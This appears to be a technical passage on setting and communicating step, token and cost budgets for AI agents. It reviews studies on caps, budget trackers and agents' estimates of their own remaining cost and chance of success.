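Failed runs often go wrong long before they end. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs of 40 to 100 steps, on tasks that the same agent solved in roughly 25% to 75% of its attempts. The study had the agent continue several times from intermediate points in each run and measured how often it still succeeded. The largest drop in success typically came 28% of the way through the run, so most of the later steps were wasted, and a new run would have had a reasonable chance of success. The sample was deliberately chosen to mix shorter, longer and capped runs, so the figure doesn't describe failures in general. It also doesn't justify capping every run at that point, because a cap would also stop runs that were going to succeed. Stopping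 a particular run because it looks hopeless is a separate technique.

A cap can stop many runs but lose few successes. In the worked example with a cap of 20, half of all runs reach the cap, but only one in five of those would have succeeded by step 60. The share of runs that reach the cap, *P*(*T* > *c*), is the most that a higher cap could add to the success rate. If this share is close to zero, raising the cap is pointless, but if it is large, the developer has to let some runs continue past the cap to find out how many would succeed.

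*NINJA* (2026), a system that searches code for the source of a bug, limits how much text each of its agents can accumulate before the agent must return an answer. When the limit was below 32,000 tokens, agents often hit it and the system located fewer bugs. At 32,000 tokens and above, they rarely hit it and accuracy levelled off.

### How the cap changes a score

A benchmark score estimates *P*(*T* ≤ *c*) over the benchmark's tasks, so it depends on both the cap and the agent. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much their six models gained when the token limit rose from the level used in published tests to a much higher one. The last column shows how many runs used up the larger budget when the agent learned after each submission whether its answer was right.

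| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Runs that used up the larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 13.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 4.2% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.5% |

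The two large gains are averages over very different models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. Part of the gain also came from letting agents submit repeatedly and counting their best answer, while published tests often allow a single submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they weren't.

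The small gains on the two software benchmarks start from limits that are already high, at 7.3 or 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports that raising the limit to 10 million improved results on these benchmarks by about 25%. Published tests of SWE-Bench Pro use limits from 50 to 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate is equivalent to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens. By their estimate, five times as many turns allow about 34 times as many tokens.

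Larger budgets have improved results more consistently in hacking tests. In AISI's work with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. On longer simulated attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens. When each doubling adds the same number of points, each further point costs more than the last, so a developer still has to decide how much to spend.

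The same model may need different caps for different kinds of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared agents on Cybench, which tests how well they carry out attacks, and BOTS v1, which tests how well they investigate security incidents. Success rose with spending on Cybench, but extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, where Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than several other agents.

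Limits also affect estimates of how fast AI is improving. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. AISI uses 80% reliability for its hacking tasks. For the strongest models it tested, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

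Longer tasks take agents more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed grew in proportion to the time a human takes, raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0. If a developer's tasks become twice as long, the cap should rise by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. The data scatter widely around this trend, so that factor is only a starting point.

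Evaluators sometimes keep a cap low on purpose. AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token limit to compare models because, without it, the models succeed on too many tasks for AISI to calculate a time horizon. By contrast, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Many coding benchmarks allow only $1 to $10, whereas one run on a large MirrorCode program cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

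### Scores without a stated cap

Readers often can't tell what limits, if any, applied to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of scores for their five benchmarks, including system cards and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no turn limit. Some may have given no limit because the tests had none.

If a test did cut runs off, its score is only a lower bound on what the agent could do with more budget. A score reported without its cap also can't rank two agents reliably. Take the agent from the worked example and a rival that succeeds at step 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise never. The rival wins 40% to 30% with a cap of 10, but loses 40% to 50% with a cap of 20. Each result is correct for its own cap, but a reader who sees only one may choose the wrong agent.

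Reaching the step limit can even count as a success. OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, on which the correct response is to report failure. Most computer-use agents report failure automatically when they reach the limit, so they get credit for these tasks by running out of steps. *OS-Symphony* reports one such success in its own results, at step 100.

The remedy is to publish the success rate at several budgets. One set of runs with a high cap is enough if the evaluator records when each run first succeeded, because those records show how many runs would have succeeded under any lower cap. *Beyond Success Rate* compared budgets this way. METR points out that this is valid only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the limit it expects. An agent that knows it has 20 steps may plan differently from one that knows it has 100, so agents that can see their budget need separate runs for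 each budget.

### Starting from measured use

For advisory budgets, Anthropic's *Task budgets* recommends first running a representative sample of tasks without a budget and recording how many tokens each one uses. The developer then starts with a budget near the 99th percentile, the amount that 99 of every 100 tasks stay within, and tries higher and lower values. Anthropic doesn't report an experiment that compares this starting point with others.

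The same method works for a hard cap, but a mistake does more harm because a hard cap at the 99th percentile stops one run in a hundred. If failed runs are much longer than successful ones, they largely determine that percentile. A developer who can tell which runs succeeded can set the cap at the 99th percentile of those runs alone, which usually gives a lower cap and stops about 1% of successful runs.

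A small sample isn't enough to find the 99th percentile. With 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that even the longest one falls below the true value. Cutting that chance to 5% takes about 300 runs. The sample runs also need a limit, because a stuck agent may never stop. That limit should be well above any cap under consideration. If many runs reach it, the developer still doesn't know how long they would take.

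The measurement must count usage the same way the limit does. Anthropic's countdown counts each tool result once and leaves out the resent transcript. For the auth.ts run, it would count about 11,500 tokens, while Docker's token ceiling would count 65,000. If a developer set Docker's ceiling to the countdown's figure, the agent would stop during its second step, before it had edited anything.

In the worked example, the 99th percentile of the successful runs is 60 steps. That cap keeps every success but uses 61.7 steps per success, nearly twice as many as the lower caps. It suits a developer who gets one attempt or can't check the answers. A developer with reliable tests can lower the cap to 20 steps and rerun the failed tasks. If the retries solve few of them, the tasks probably need longer runs and the cap should go back up.

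## Telling the agent how much budget is left

A language model chooses its next action based on the text it receives. If that text doesn't mention the cap, an agent with two steps left behaves as it would with a hundred. In the auth.ts example, a cap of two steps ends the run before the edit. An agent told it had two steps could skip the first test run, read the files in step 1 and make the edit in step 2.

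In the notation of the previous section, a hidden cap *c* doesn't change *T*, the step at which a run would succeed. It only decides which runs get that far. A visible cap can change *T* itself:

$$\text{hidden cap: } P(T \le c) \qquad\qquad \text{visible cap: } P(T_c \le c)$$

Here *T_c* is the step at which a run would succeed if the agent knows its cap is *c*. Raising a hidden cap does little if few runs reach it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions by searching the web. With a hidden limit of 30 searches, 9.2% of runs reached it. With a limit of 100, none did, and the average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent usually stopped because it had a plausible answer or was stuck, and it could not know that most of its allowance was unused.

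Routers, which pick a model for each step, have a similar problem. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training*, trained a router to choose between a cheap and an expensive model. The router didn't fully adapt to different hard caps, and they suggest giving future routers the remaining budget as an input.

### What the Budget Tracker inserts

Liu and colleagues' Budget Tracker is text that the harness adds to the agent's prompt, so it requires no training. The agent has one tool that searches the web and another that opens pages, each with its own allowance. The opening prompt contains an explanation of the allowances and a recommended way of working for each level of remaining budget. After every tool result, the harness adds a short block listing the number of searches and page visits used and remaining.

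| Budget left | Recommended calls per step | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied searches, up to 2 or 3 pages | Explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 precise searches, 1 or 2 pages | Fill the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 search, at most 1 page | Check one fact or finish |
| Under 10%, or one tool used up | 1 search or page, only if essential | Answer, or return "None" if still unsure |

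The agent can send several searches in one tool call, but each counts separately. An agent that starts with 100 searches and sends five per step leaves the top band after seven steps.

The main test used three sets of questions: BrowseComp, with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online; BrowseComp-ZH, with 289 similar questions in Chinese; and HLE-Search, with 200 questions that require searching, taken from Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent could make up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over three runs, with the spread between runs.

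| Model | Tracker | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 12.6 ± 1.2 | 31.5 ± 1.5 | 20.5 ± 0.5 |
| | Yes | 14.6 ± 1.2 | 32.9 ± 0.5 | 21.8 ± 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 9.7 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 0.7 | 14.7 ± 1.1 |
| | Yes | 10.7 ± 0.2 | 28.7 ± 1.7 | 17.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 12.2 ± 0.6 | 29.1 ± 1.7 | 20.5 ± 0.5 |
| | Yes | 14.0 ± 0.5 | 31.1 ± 1.2 | 23.0 ± 0.5 |

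The gains are small, between 1.0 and 2.6 points, and in six of the nine comparisons the ranges with and without the tracker overlap. If the spread is a standard deviation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 2.0 points on BrowseComp is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence from three runs. The nine results together are more convincing because all are positive. If the tracker had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all nine would be positive only once in 512 times. The comparisons share models and questions, so they aren't fully independent, but the effect is probably real. The test added the running count and the advice together, so it can't show which one helped.

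### Cheaper than what?

Liu and colleagues also varied the limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. The last column below is the cost per question divided by the share of correct answers.

| Tracker | Limit per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
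| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did as well as it did with a limit of 100 and no tracker, at 31% lower cost. The saving came from the lower limit, and the tracker kept accuracy from falling with it. When both agents had a limit of 10, the tracker raised accuracy by 2.5 points but also raised the cost by 31%, partly because the agent opened nearly twice as many pages. The cost per correct answer was almost the same with and without the tracker.

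The figures without the tracker also show how noisy these measurements are. When the limit rose from 10 to 30, the number of searches rose by three-quarters but accuracy hardly changed. When it rose from 30 to 100, accuracy rose by 2.1 points with almost no extra searching. Some of that rise is probably due to chance, and some of the tracker's 2.5-point gain may be too.

### When the limit cuts runs off

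The tracker had a much larger effect on coding. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a limit on total tool calls. When the limit was 50, the agent solved 36.8% of tasks without the tracker and 55.4% with it. It made about 46 calls either way, and the cost was nearly the same (18.5 and 18.9 cents). A difference of 18.6 points over 500 tasks is far too large to be due to chance.

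Runs averaged 46 calls under a limit of 50, so many must have ended at or near the limit. An agent that can see how many calls remain may be able to finish its repair before they run out. With a limit of 70, fewer runs came that close and the gap shrank to 7 points, 63.0% against 70.0%. A developer free to raise the limit would have gained more from that than from adding the tracker, since going from 50 to 70 calls without the tracker added 26 points for about 3 cents per task.

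In the web-search test, by contrast, no Gemini 2.5 Pro run without the tracker reached 100 searches, so the tracker could help only by getting the agent to search more or choose its searches better, not by getting it to finish in time. τ²-bench, which simulates conversations with customers, shows both effects. On its 114 retail tasks, with a limit of 10 calls, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average success rate from 47.8% to 55.5% and reduced the average number of calls from 6.3 to 5.4. With a limit of 50, the success rate rose from 59.0% to 63.2% and the agent made slightly more calls. The share of tasks it solved in all four attempts rose more, from 26.3% to 36.0%.

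These results come from large commercial models. Lamb and colleagues found that small models gain little from being told their budget unless they also receive training.

### BATS: planning and checking by remaining budget

BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), a system by Liu and colleagues, adds planning and checking to the tracker. It first sorts the clues in a question into broad clues and narrow details. Broad clues, such as a person's profession, help find candidates, and narrow details help confirm or exclude them. Searching for a narrow detail first sometimes leads straight to the answer, but it can also use up the budget without producing any candidates.

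The agent keeps its plan as a branching checklist. Each step has a status (pending, done, failed or partial) and a record of the searches and page visits it used. Failed steps stay on the list so the agent doesn't repeat them. The prompt includes an instruction to consider the remaining budget whenever the agent revises the plan.

When the agent proposes an answer, a second prompt has the model check it against each clue, marking the clue as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify so far. The model then makes one of three decisions:

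- It accepts the answer if every clue is satisfied.
- It continues on the same path if a few clues remain unverified, the path looks promising and the budget allows more work.
- It changes direction if it has found a contradiction or a dead end, or if too little budget remains to repair the current plan.

When the agent changes direction, it starts a new attempt, and a summary of what it found and why the last attempt failed replaces the old transcript. Even after accepting an answer, the agent keeps making fresh attempts until it has used up one of its allowances. The model then picks the best of the accepted answers.

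With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, 46.0% of BrowseComp-ZH and 27.0% of HLE-Search. The plain agent scored 12.6%, 31.5% and 20.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4, BATS scored 19.1% on BrowseComp and the plain agent 12.2%. Deep Research, which OpenAI trained for this kind of research, scored 51.5% on BrowseComp.

The plain agent is a weak comparison because it left most of its allowance unused. BATS made 87 searches per BrowseComp question and cost about $1.10, 11 times as much as the plain agent, for roughly twice the accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore compared BATS with a plain agent that kept starting new runs until the budget was gone and then gave its most common answer. On 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate at every budget. A version of BATS that stops at the first accepted answer reached 37% on BrowseComp-ZH for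 about 23 cents per question, while the repeated plain runs needed more than 50 cents for a similar result.

Removing parts of the system shows where its gain on BrowseComp came from. The Budget Tracker alone took Gemini 2.5 Pro from 12.6% to 14.6%. Planning and checking raised this to 18.7% when the agent stopped at its first accepted answer, and using the rest of the budget for further attempts raised it to 24.6%. About half of the improvement therefore came from calls that the plain agent had left unused. Checking mattered more than planning here, since accuracy fell to 15.4% without checking and 17.0% without planning. On HLE-Search, the system scored lower without planning (20.0%) than without both planning and checking (21.5%), but the difference was three questions, so the benchmark is too small for such comparisons.

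### "You still have remaining tool budget"

A harness can also cite the remaining budget to keep an agent working when it tries to stop. In another test by Liu and colleagues, the harness answered each proposed answer with a message that began "Wait, you still have remaining tool budget" and told the agent to look at other sources before concluding. The harness stopped doing this after five consecutive responses without a tool call. The message raised the plain agent's accuracy up to a plateau, while an agent that also had the tracker kept improving beyond that point.

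The method adapts budget forcing, which *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced for models that reason at length before answering. These models write a special marker when they finish reasoning. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the marker early, and the model answers from its reasoning so far. To lengthen it, the program blocks the marker and inserts "Wait". In one example, a model that had counted two r's in "raspberry" counted again after "Wait" and found three.

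Blocking the marker raised the s1 model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. The gains levelled off after six blocks, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested five models and found that adding "Wait" rarely changed an answer. DeepSeek-V3 kept the same answer 85% of the time after the first "Wait" and 98% of the time after the second. The s1 model got one more problem right after the fourth "Wait" and got it wrong again after the fifth. A program that can't check which answer is right can't determine when to stop adding the word. Most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in these experiments came from the other half of the method, which forces the model to stop early and so makes it get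 more answers wrong.

This criticism applies less to an agent with tools, because another search may find a fact the model didn't have, while rereading its own reasoning gives it nothing new. If the first answer was right, though, the message can only make the agent use more of the budget or replace that answer with a wrong one.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried relying on the model to keep to a limit stated in the prompt. The model stayed within a token limit in only two of five test settings because it couldn't reliably count tokens, even after being trained to do so. When they limited reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, so the total length hardly changed. This is a good reason to have a program do the counting and give the model the result.

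### Letting a program do the planning

Some systems go further and let a program outside the model decide how the remaining budget affects the search. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, do this with a tree of partial investigations. After each tool result, the model rates how much the latest step added, and the program updates the value *V* of that branch. It then picks the next branch to extend at random, with weights that depend on the budget:

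$$w = V^{1/r}$$

Here *r* is the fraction of the tool-call budget or the token budget that remains, whichever is lower. Suppose two branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4. The program picks the better branch 67% of the time with the full budget left, 80% with half left, and 94% with a quarter left. The search therefore starts broad and narrows as the budget runs out.

On four sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 33.8% correctly with this method and five tool calls. Taking a majority vote over repeated plain runs scored 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with twenty. With ten calls, the method scored 30.9% without the budget rule and 38.8% with it. Picking branches at random scored 21.5%, below the 26.8% for repeated plain runs.

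INTENT, a system by a different group, handles tools that charge different prices. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, have it check each call before the agent makes it. INTENT simulates the rest of the agent's plan on the assumption that every call works, then estimates each call's true cost by dividing its price by its chance of success, to allow for retries. It lets the call through if the agent can afford it now and the whole plan fits the remaining budget *B*:

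$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{\text{price}_k}{\rho_k} \le B$$

where *ρ_k* is the chance that call *k* gives the agent what it needs, and *γ* sets how cautious the system is. Suppose an agent has 50 units left and plans two calls with prices of 10 and 20, each with a 50% chance of success. The prices add up to 30, but the estimate is 20 + 40 = 60, so with *γ* at 1 INTENT blocks the first call and shows the agent the projected plan. With *γ* at 0.8, the estimate falls to 48 and the call goes ahead.

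The test used 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50 units and tools priced at random between 5 and 50. In one condition, the model received the prices and a running total, but nothing enforced the budget. With this information, the share of GPT-4.1 mini's runs that stayed within budget rose from 34.5% to 67.2%, and the share of tasks it solved within budget rose from 19.1% to 30.9%. For GPT-5 nano, the same measures rose from 24.7% to 87.6% and from 18.1% to 48.5%. About a third of GPT-4.1 mini's runs still overspent.

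A simple method that blocks calls that would exceed the budget and makes the agent try another approach solved more tasks, 44.9% with the first model and 57.2% with the second. INTENT solved 63.8% and 76.0%, but used 1.7 and 2.4 times as many tokens as an agent with no cost information. BATS solved about 53% with either model and used four to six times as many tokens, though it was built for web searches, which are quite different from these tasks.

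*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) tests a budget controller that chooses whether the agent should search, split up the question or answer. The controller helped most under strict budgets, and a larger budget didn't always improve results. Better control at the answering stage couldn't make up for having retrieved the wrong documents.

### Counting down the time

Elapsed time is harder for a model to track than steps, because a transcript shows each step but usually not how long it took. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tests this with pairs of agents that negotiate for four, five or six minutes. Some agents are told only the total time at the start, while others are also told before every turn how many seconds remain. The second group does better, which suggests that the models don't keep track of time well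 by themselves.

The agent can also check the time when it needs to. *Timely Machine* (2026) trained a small model to call a timer and adjust its reasoning. When the time limit was cut by a quarter, the model finished more tasks on time than Qwen3-8B, which did not adapt. The extra answers did not raise accuracy much on hard questions, but most of the on-time answers to easier mathematics questions were correct.

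According to *AgentTime*, agents still misjudge their running time even when given timestamps. An agent with a timestamp also has to calculate how much time is left, which a countdown would show directly.

### Anthropic's task budgets

Anthropic's API has a built-in countdown. The developer sets a token budget that covers all the steps the model takes in response to one user message, and Anthropic's server shows the model a running count of the tokens left. The model uses the count to pace itself and, when few tokens remain, to finish with a summary or progress report.

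The countdown covers the model's reasoning, tool calls and text, plus the tool results it reads. Each of these counts only once, even when the transcript is resent. Anthropic illustrates this with an agent that checks a code repository for security problems on a budget of 100,000 tokens.

| Request | New tokens counted | Budget left | Tokens sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 (reasoning and a tool call) | 95,000 | 20 |
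| 2 | 6,800 (a 2,800-token tool result, then 4,000 of reasoning and a tool call) | 88,200 | 7,800 |
| 3 | 7,200 (a 1,200-token tool result, then a 6,000-token report) | 81,000 | 13,000 |

Developers can also send their own figure for the remaining budget. Some programs mistakenly subtract what each step used from that figure while still sending the full transcript, so the server subtracts the same tokens again. In the example, the third request would start from 88,200, the server would subtract the 11,800 tokens already in the transcript, and the countdown would end near 69,200 instead of 81,000. In a long run, the countdown would reach zero when the model had used only about half of its budget.

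The model then wraps up too early. Anthropic noted in June 2026 that the server shows the countdown only to the model, so the cause is hard to find. Changing the budget figure with every request also prevents caching, which makes each step more expensive.

When a developer's own program compacts the transcript, it needs to subtract the removed tokens from the budget and send the server the result, because the server can't count tokens that are no longer there. If the budget is 128,000 tokens and the program has removed messages worth 45,000, it should send 83,000. The server then subtracts everything still in the transcript, including the new summary. The program keeps sending 83,000 with every request until it compacts the transcript again. If Anthropic's server does the compacting, it carries the count over itself.

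A new message from the user resets the budget, but the countdown currently still subtracts earlier exchanges that remain in the transcript. If the user replied "Continue" after the security check, the model would start with about 81,000 tokens rather than 100,000.

The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. Anthropic recommends also setting the hard limit on output tokens, which applies to each request and cuts off the response when it is reached. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, and the model may refuse a task if the budget is clearly too small for it. The documentation gives no figures for how often the models stay within budget, so developers have to measure this on their own tasks.

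In June 2026, the feature supported four models in the Fable, Mythos and Opus lines. It now supports ten in those lines, from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9 according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). It also supports the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but not Sonnet 5 or older models such as Opus 4.6. The feature is still in beta and isn't available in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, or in Managed Agents, which has the enforced dollar cap instead.

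## Predicting the cost of a task and giving up on hopeless runs

An agent that knows its remaining budget still has to decide whether to use it. Continuing makes sense only while the expected gain from more work exceeds its expected cost:

$$p \times V > R$$

Here *p* is the chance that the run succeeds if it continues, *V* is the value of a success and *R* is the average cost of the remaining work. Money already spent doesn't appear, because stopping won't bring it back. Suppose a solution is worth $5, the run has cost $3 so far and finishing would cost another $1 on average. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%. The agent should go on at 30%, where the expected return is $1.50, and stop at 10%, where it is 50 cents.

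A developer who can start again needs a stricter rule. If solving the task with new runs costs $2 on average, success in the current run saves only that $2, so the current run is worth another $1 only if its chance of success is above 50%.

The agent can also spend a little money to learn more, then decide again. A 5-cent test run may be worthwhile even when finishing the whole job doesn't yet look worth the cost.

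All of this requires estimates of *p* and *R*. Models tend to overestimate their chance of success and underestimate the cost, and both errors make them more likely to continue.

### Estimates before the work starts

Bai and colleagues had eight models estimate their own token use on 500 SWE-bench tasks before starting. Each model could inspect the code and run commands, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation. All eight models usually guessed too low. The error was largest for input tokens, where the estimates stayed low even when the actual totals reached the millions.

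Making the estimates also added to the cost. Sonnet 4.5's estimates cost about a third as much as doing the task, and those of two older Sonnet models cost more than twice as much as the task. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as the task and correlated moderately with the actual costs.

Agents misjudge their chance of success too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance. If a solution is worth $5 and finishing costs $2, an agent that predicts a 77% chance calculates an expected value of $3.85 and continues. The true expected value is $1.10, which is less than the cost, so it should stop. Seeing more of the work didn't reliably improve the estimates. Estimates made before a run tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews afterwards,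 although the difference wasn't always significant. Telling the model to look for bugs produced the estimates closest to the real success rates.

### How BAGEN tests estimates during a run

*BAGEN* (Budget-Aware Agent) tests whether models can estimate partway through a task how many more tokens they will need. It records a complete run without enforcing a budget. It then replays the transcript up to each step except the last, adds a summary of the tokens used so far, and prompts the same model for an estimate. The model gives a range, or "impossible" if it predicts that the run can't succeed within the budget. The token counts leave out the resent transcript.

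In an example from *BAGEN*, an agent has a budget of 1,400 tokens to find which college the author of *The Hobbit* attended. It uses 420 tokens finding the author, 390 finding the college and 180 answering, or 990 in total. After the first search, the agent predicts that it needs another 450 to 700 tokens, and it uses 570. After the second, it predicts 120 to 250 and uses 180.

The study scores the answers in three ways. Its feasibility score measures how well the model distinguishes runs that will succeed within the budget from runs that won't. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for each verdict. An F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of the model's verdicts of that kind that are right, with recall *Q*, the share of the actual cases that it finds:

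$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P + Q}$$

Early failure detection is the F1 score for the "impossible" label alone. Every step of a failed run counts as a case, so a model that predicts "impossible" only near the end has low recall.

Interval quality applies to runs that succeed. A range that misses the true remaining cost *R*, or a verdict of "impossible", scores zero. A range from *L* to *H* that contains *R* scores:

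$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{H - L}{R}\right)$$

In the *Hobbit* example, the first range scores 0.56 and the second 0.28. The second range spans fewer tokens but is wider relative to the 180 tokens that remain.

The test uses four environments:

- Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which one wrong push can make a solution impossible. The budget is 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1 asks questions that require facts from several documents, with a budget of 3,500 tokens.
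- SWE-bench asks for repairs to real software, in runs of up to 160 steps.
- Warehouse simulates about five months at an electronics distributor, using real sales data. The agent has to reach a target amount of cash within limits on cost, time and storage space.

Each of five models completed 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments.

### Optimism and late alarms

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. On failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little.

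The estimates changed as the runs went on, but didn't always improve. Including the later steps raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's feasibility score on Sokoban by 21.9 points and lowered Qwen3-235B's on SWE-bench by 12.5.

The models' rankings on SWE-bench varied by measure. The last column gives the tokens the harness would have saved on failed runs by stopping at the first "impossible".

| Model | Tasks solved | Feasibility score | Failure detection | Ranges containing the true cost | Tokens saved on failed runs |
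|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 51.1% | 48.8% | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 37.7% | 23.4% | 22.3% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 58.2% | 52.0% | 23.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 40.2% | 21.2% | 44.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 35.1% | 32.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

*BAGEN* concludes that skill at a task is only weakly related to skill at estimating its cost, with a correlation of about 0.35. However, it gives this figure for three different pairs of measures: task success and the share of ranges containing the true cost, task success and feasibility, and that share and feasibility. The published results match the figure only for the last pair, which has a correlation of 0.33 over all 20 combinations. Task success has a correlation of about 0.45 with each of the other two measures, over the 15 combinations that have a success rate (Warehouse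 has none). Fifteen points from five models are too few to tell a weak relationship from a fairly strong one.

### Stopping on "impossible"

Across the four environments, stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. *BAGEN* puts the loss at 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points of success. The results by environment are much less uniform:

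| Environment | Tokens saved on failed runs | Share of all steps with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 11% to 48% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19% | 0% to 1.2% |
| SWE-bench | 7% to 51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42% to 91% | 3.9% to 14.8% |

Warehouse has the largest savings and 97% of the false alarms, any one of which is enough to end a run. Its runs have no natural success or failure, so the study gives each recorded run a cash target and resource limits, chosen so that half of the cases are achievable. The false-alarm rates are calculated over steps from all the runs, so the rate on the achievable half was about twice as high, reaching 30% for Qwen3-235B.

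The coding result is more encouraging, since no model raised a false alarm in the 512 steps sampled from its runs. But it is based on only 18 to 40 failed runs per model.

The savings are also hypothetical. The models answered questions about recorded runs, and the agents in those runs never saw the answers. In live use, each question would use tokens that the study doesn't count, and the answer might change what the agent does next. A recorded failure also doesn't prove that the run was hopeless, because another attempt from the same step might have succeeded.

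Tasks in two of the environments are very short compared with real work. Opus averaged 1.8 steps per question on Search-R1, which leaves almost nothing to predict, while a coding run can use millions of tokens. The models also ran with reasoning off or set low, and they might estimate better with more reasoning.

### Training a model to estimate

*BAGEN* also trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to make these estimates on an easier version of Sokoban. The model first learned from 794 examples that included the right answer. On a test set split evenly between possible and impossible cases, its accuracy at telling them apart rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Always answering "impossible" would score 50%, so the low starting figure exaggerates the gain.

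Predicting the number of tokens needed was harder. The untrained model's ranges contained the true number in 10.5% of the possible cases. After the examples and a round of reinforcement learning, the best-known version reached 47%, and the midpoint of its ranges was typically off by 28%. Other versions covered more than 90% of cases, but their ranges were about 2,000 tokens wide on a task with a budget of 2,500, so they were of little use for predicting when a run would end.

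Reinforcement learning without the examples failed, and in two of three attempts the model answered "impossible" every time. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on another. When the same 7B model was trained on SWE-bench, its feasibility predictions were 28.9% accurate and none of its cost ranges contained the true cost. The 90% figure from a small puzzle therefore doesn't carry over to software work.

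### Forecasts from past runs

A separate program can learn to forecast costs from recorded runs. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) trains small decision-tree models on features such as the length of the last request, the number of plan items left and the number of recent steps without progress. The program predicts transcript growth separately because every later step processes the added tokens again. It updates its forecast after every model call, and the forecasts for a whole run take about 33 milliseconds in total.

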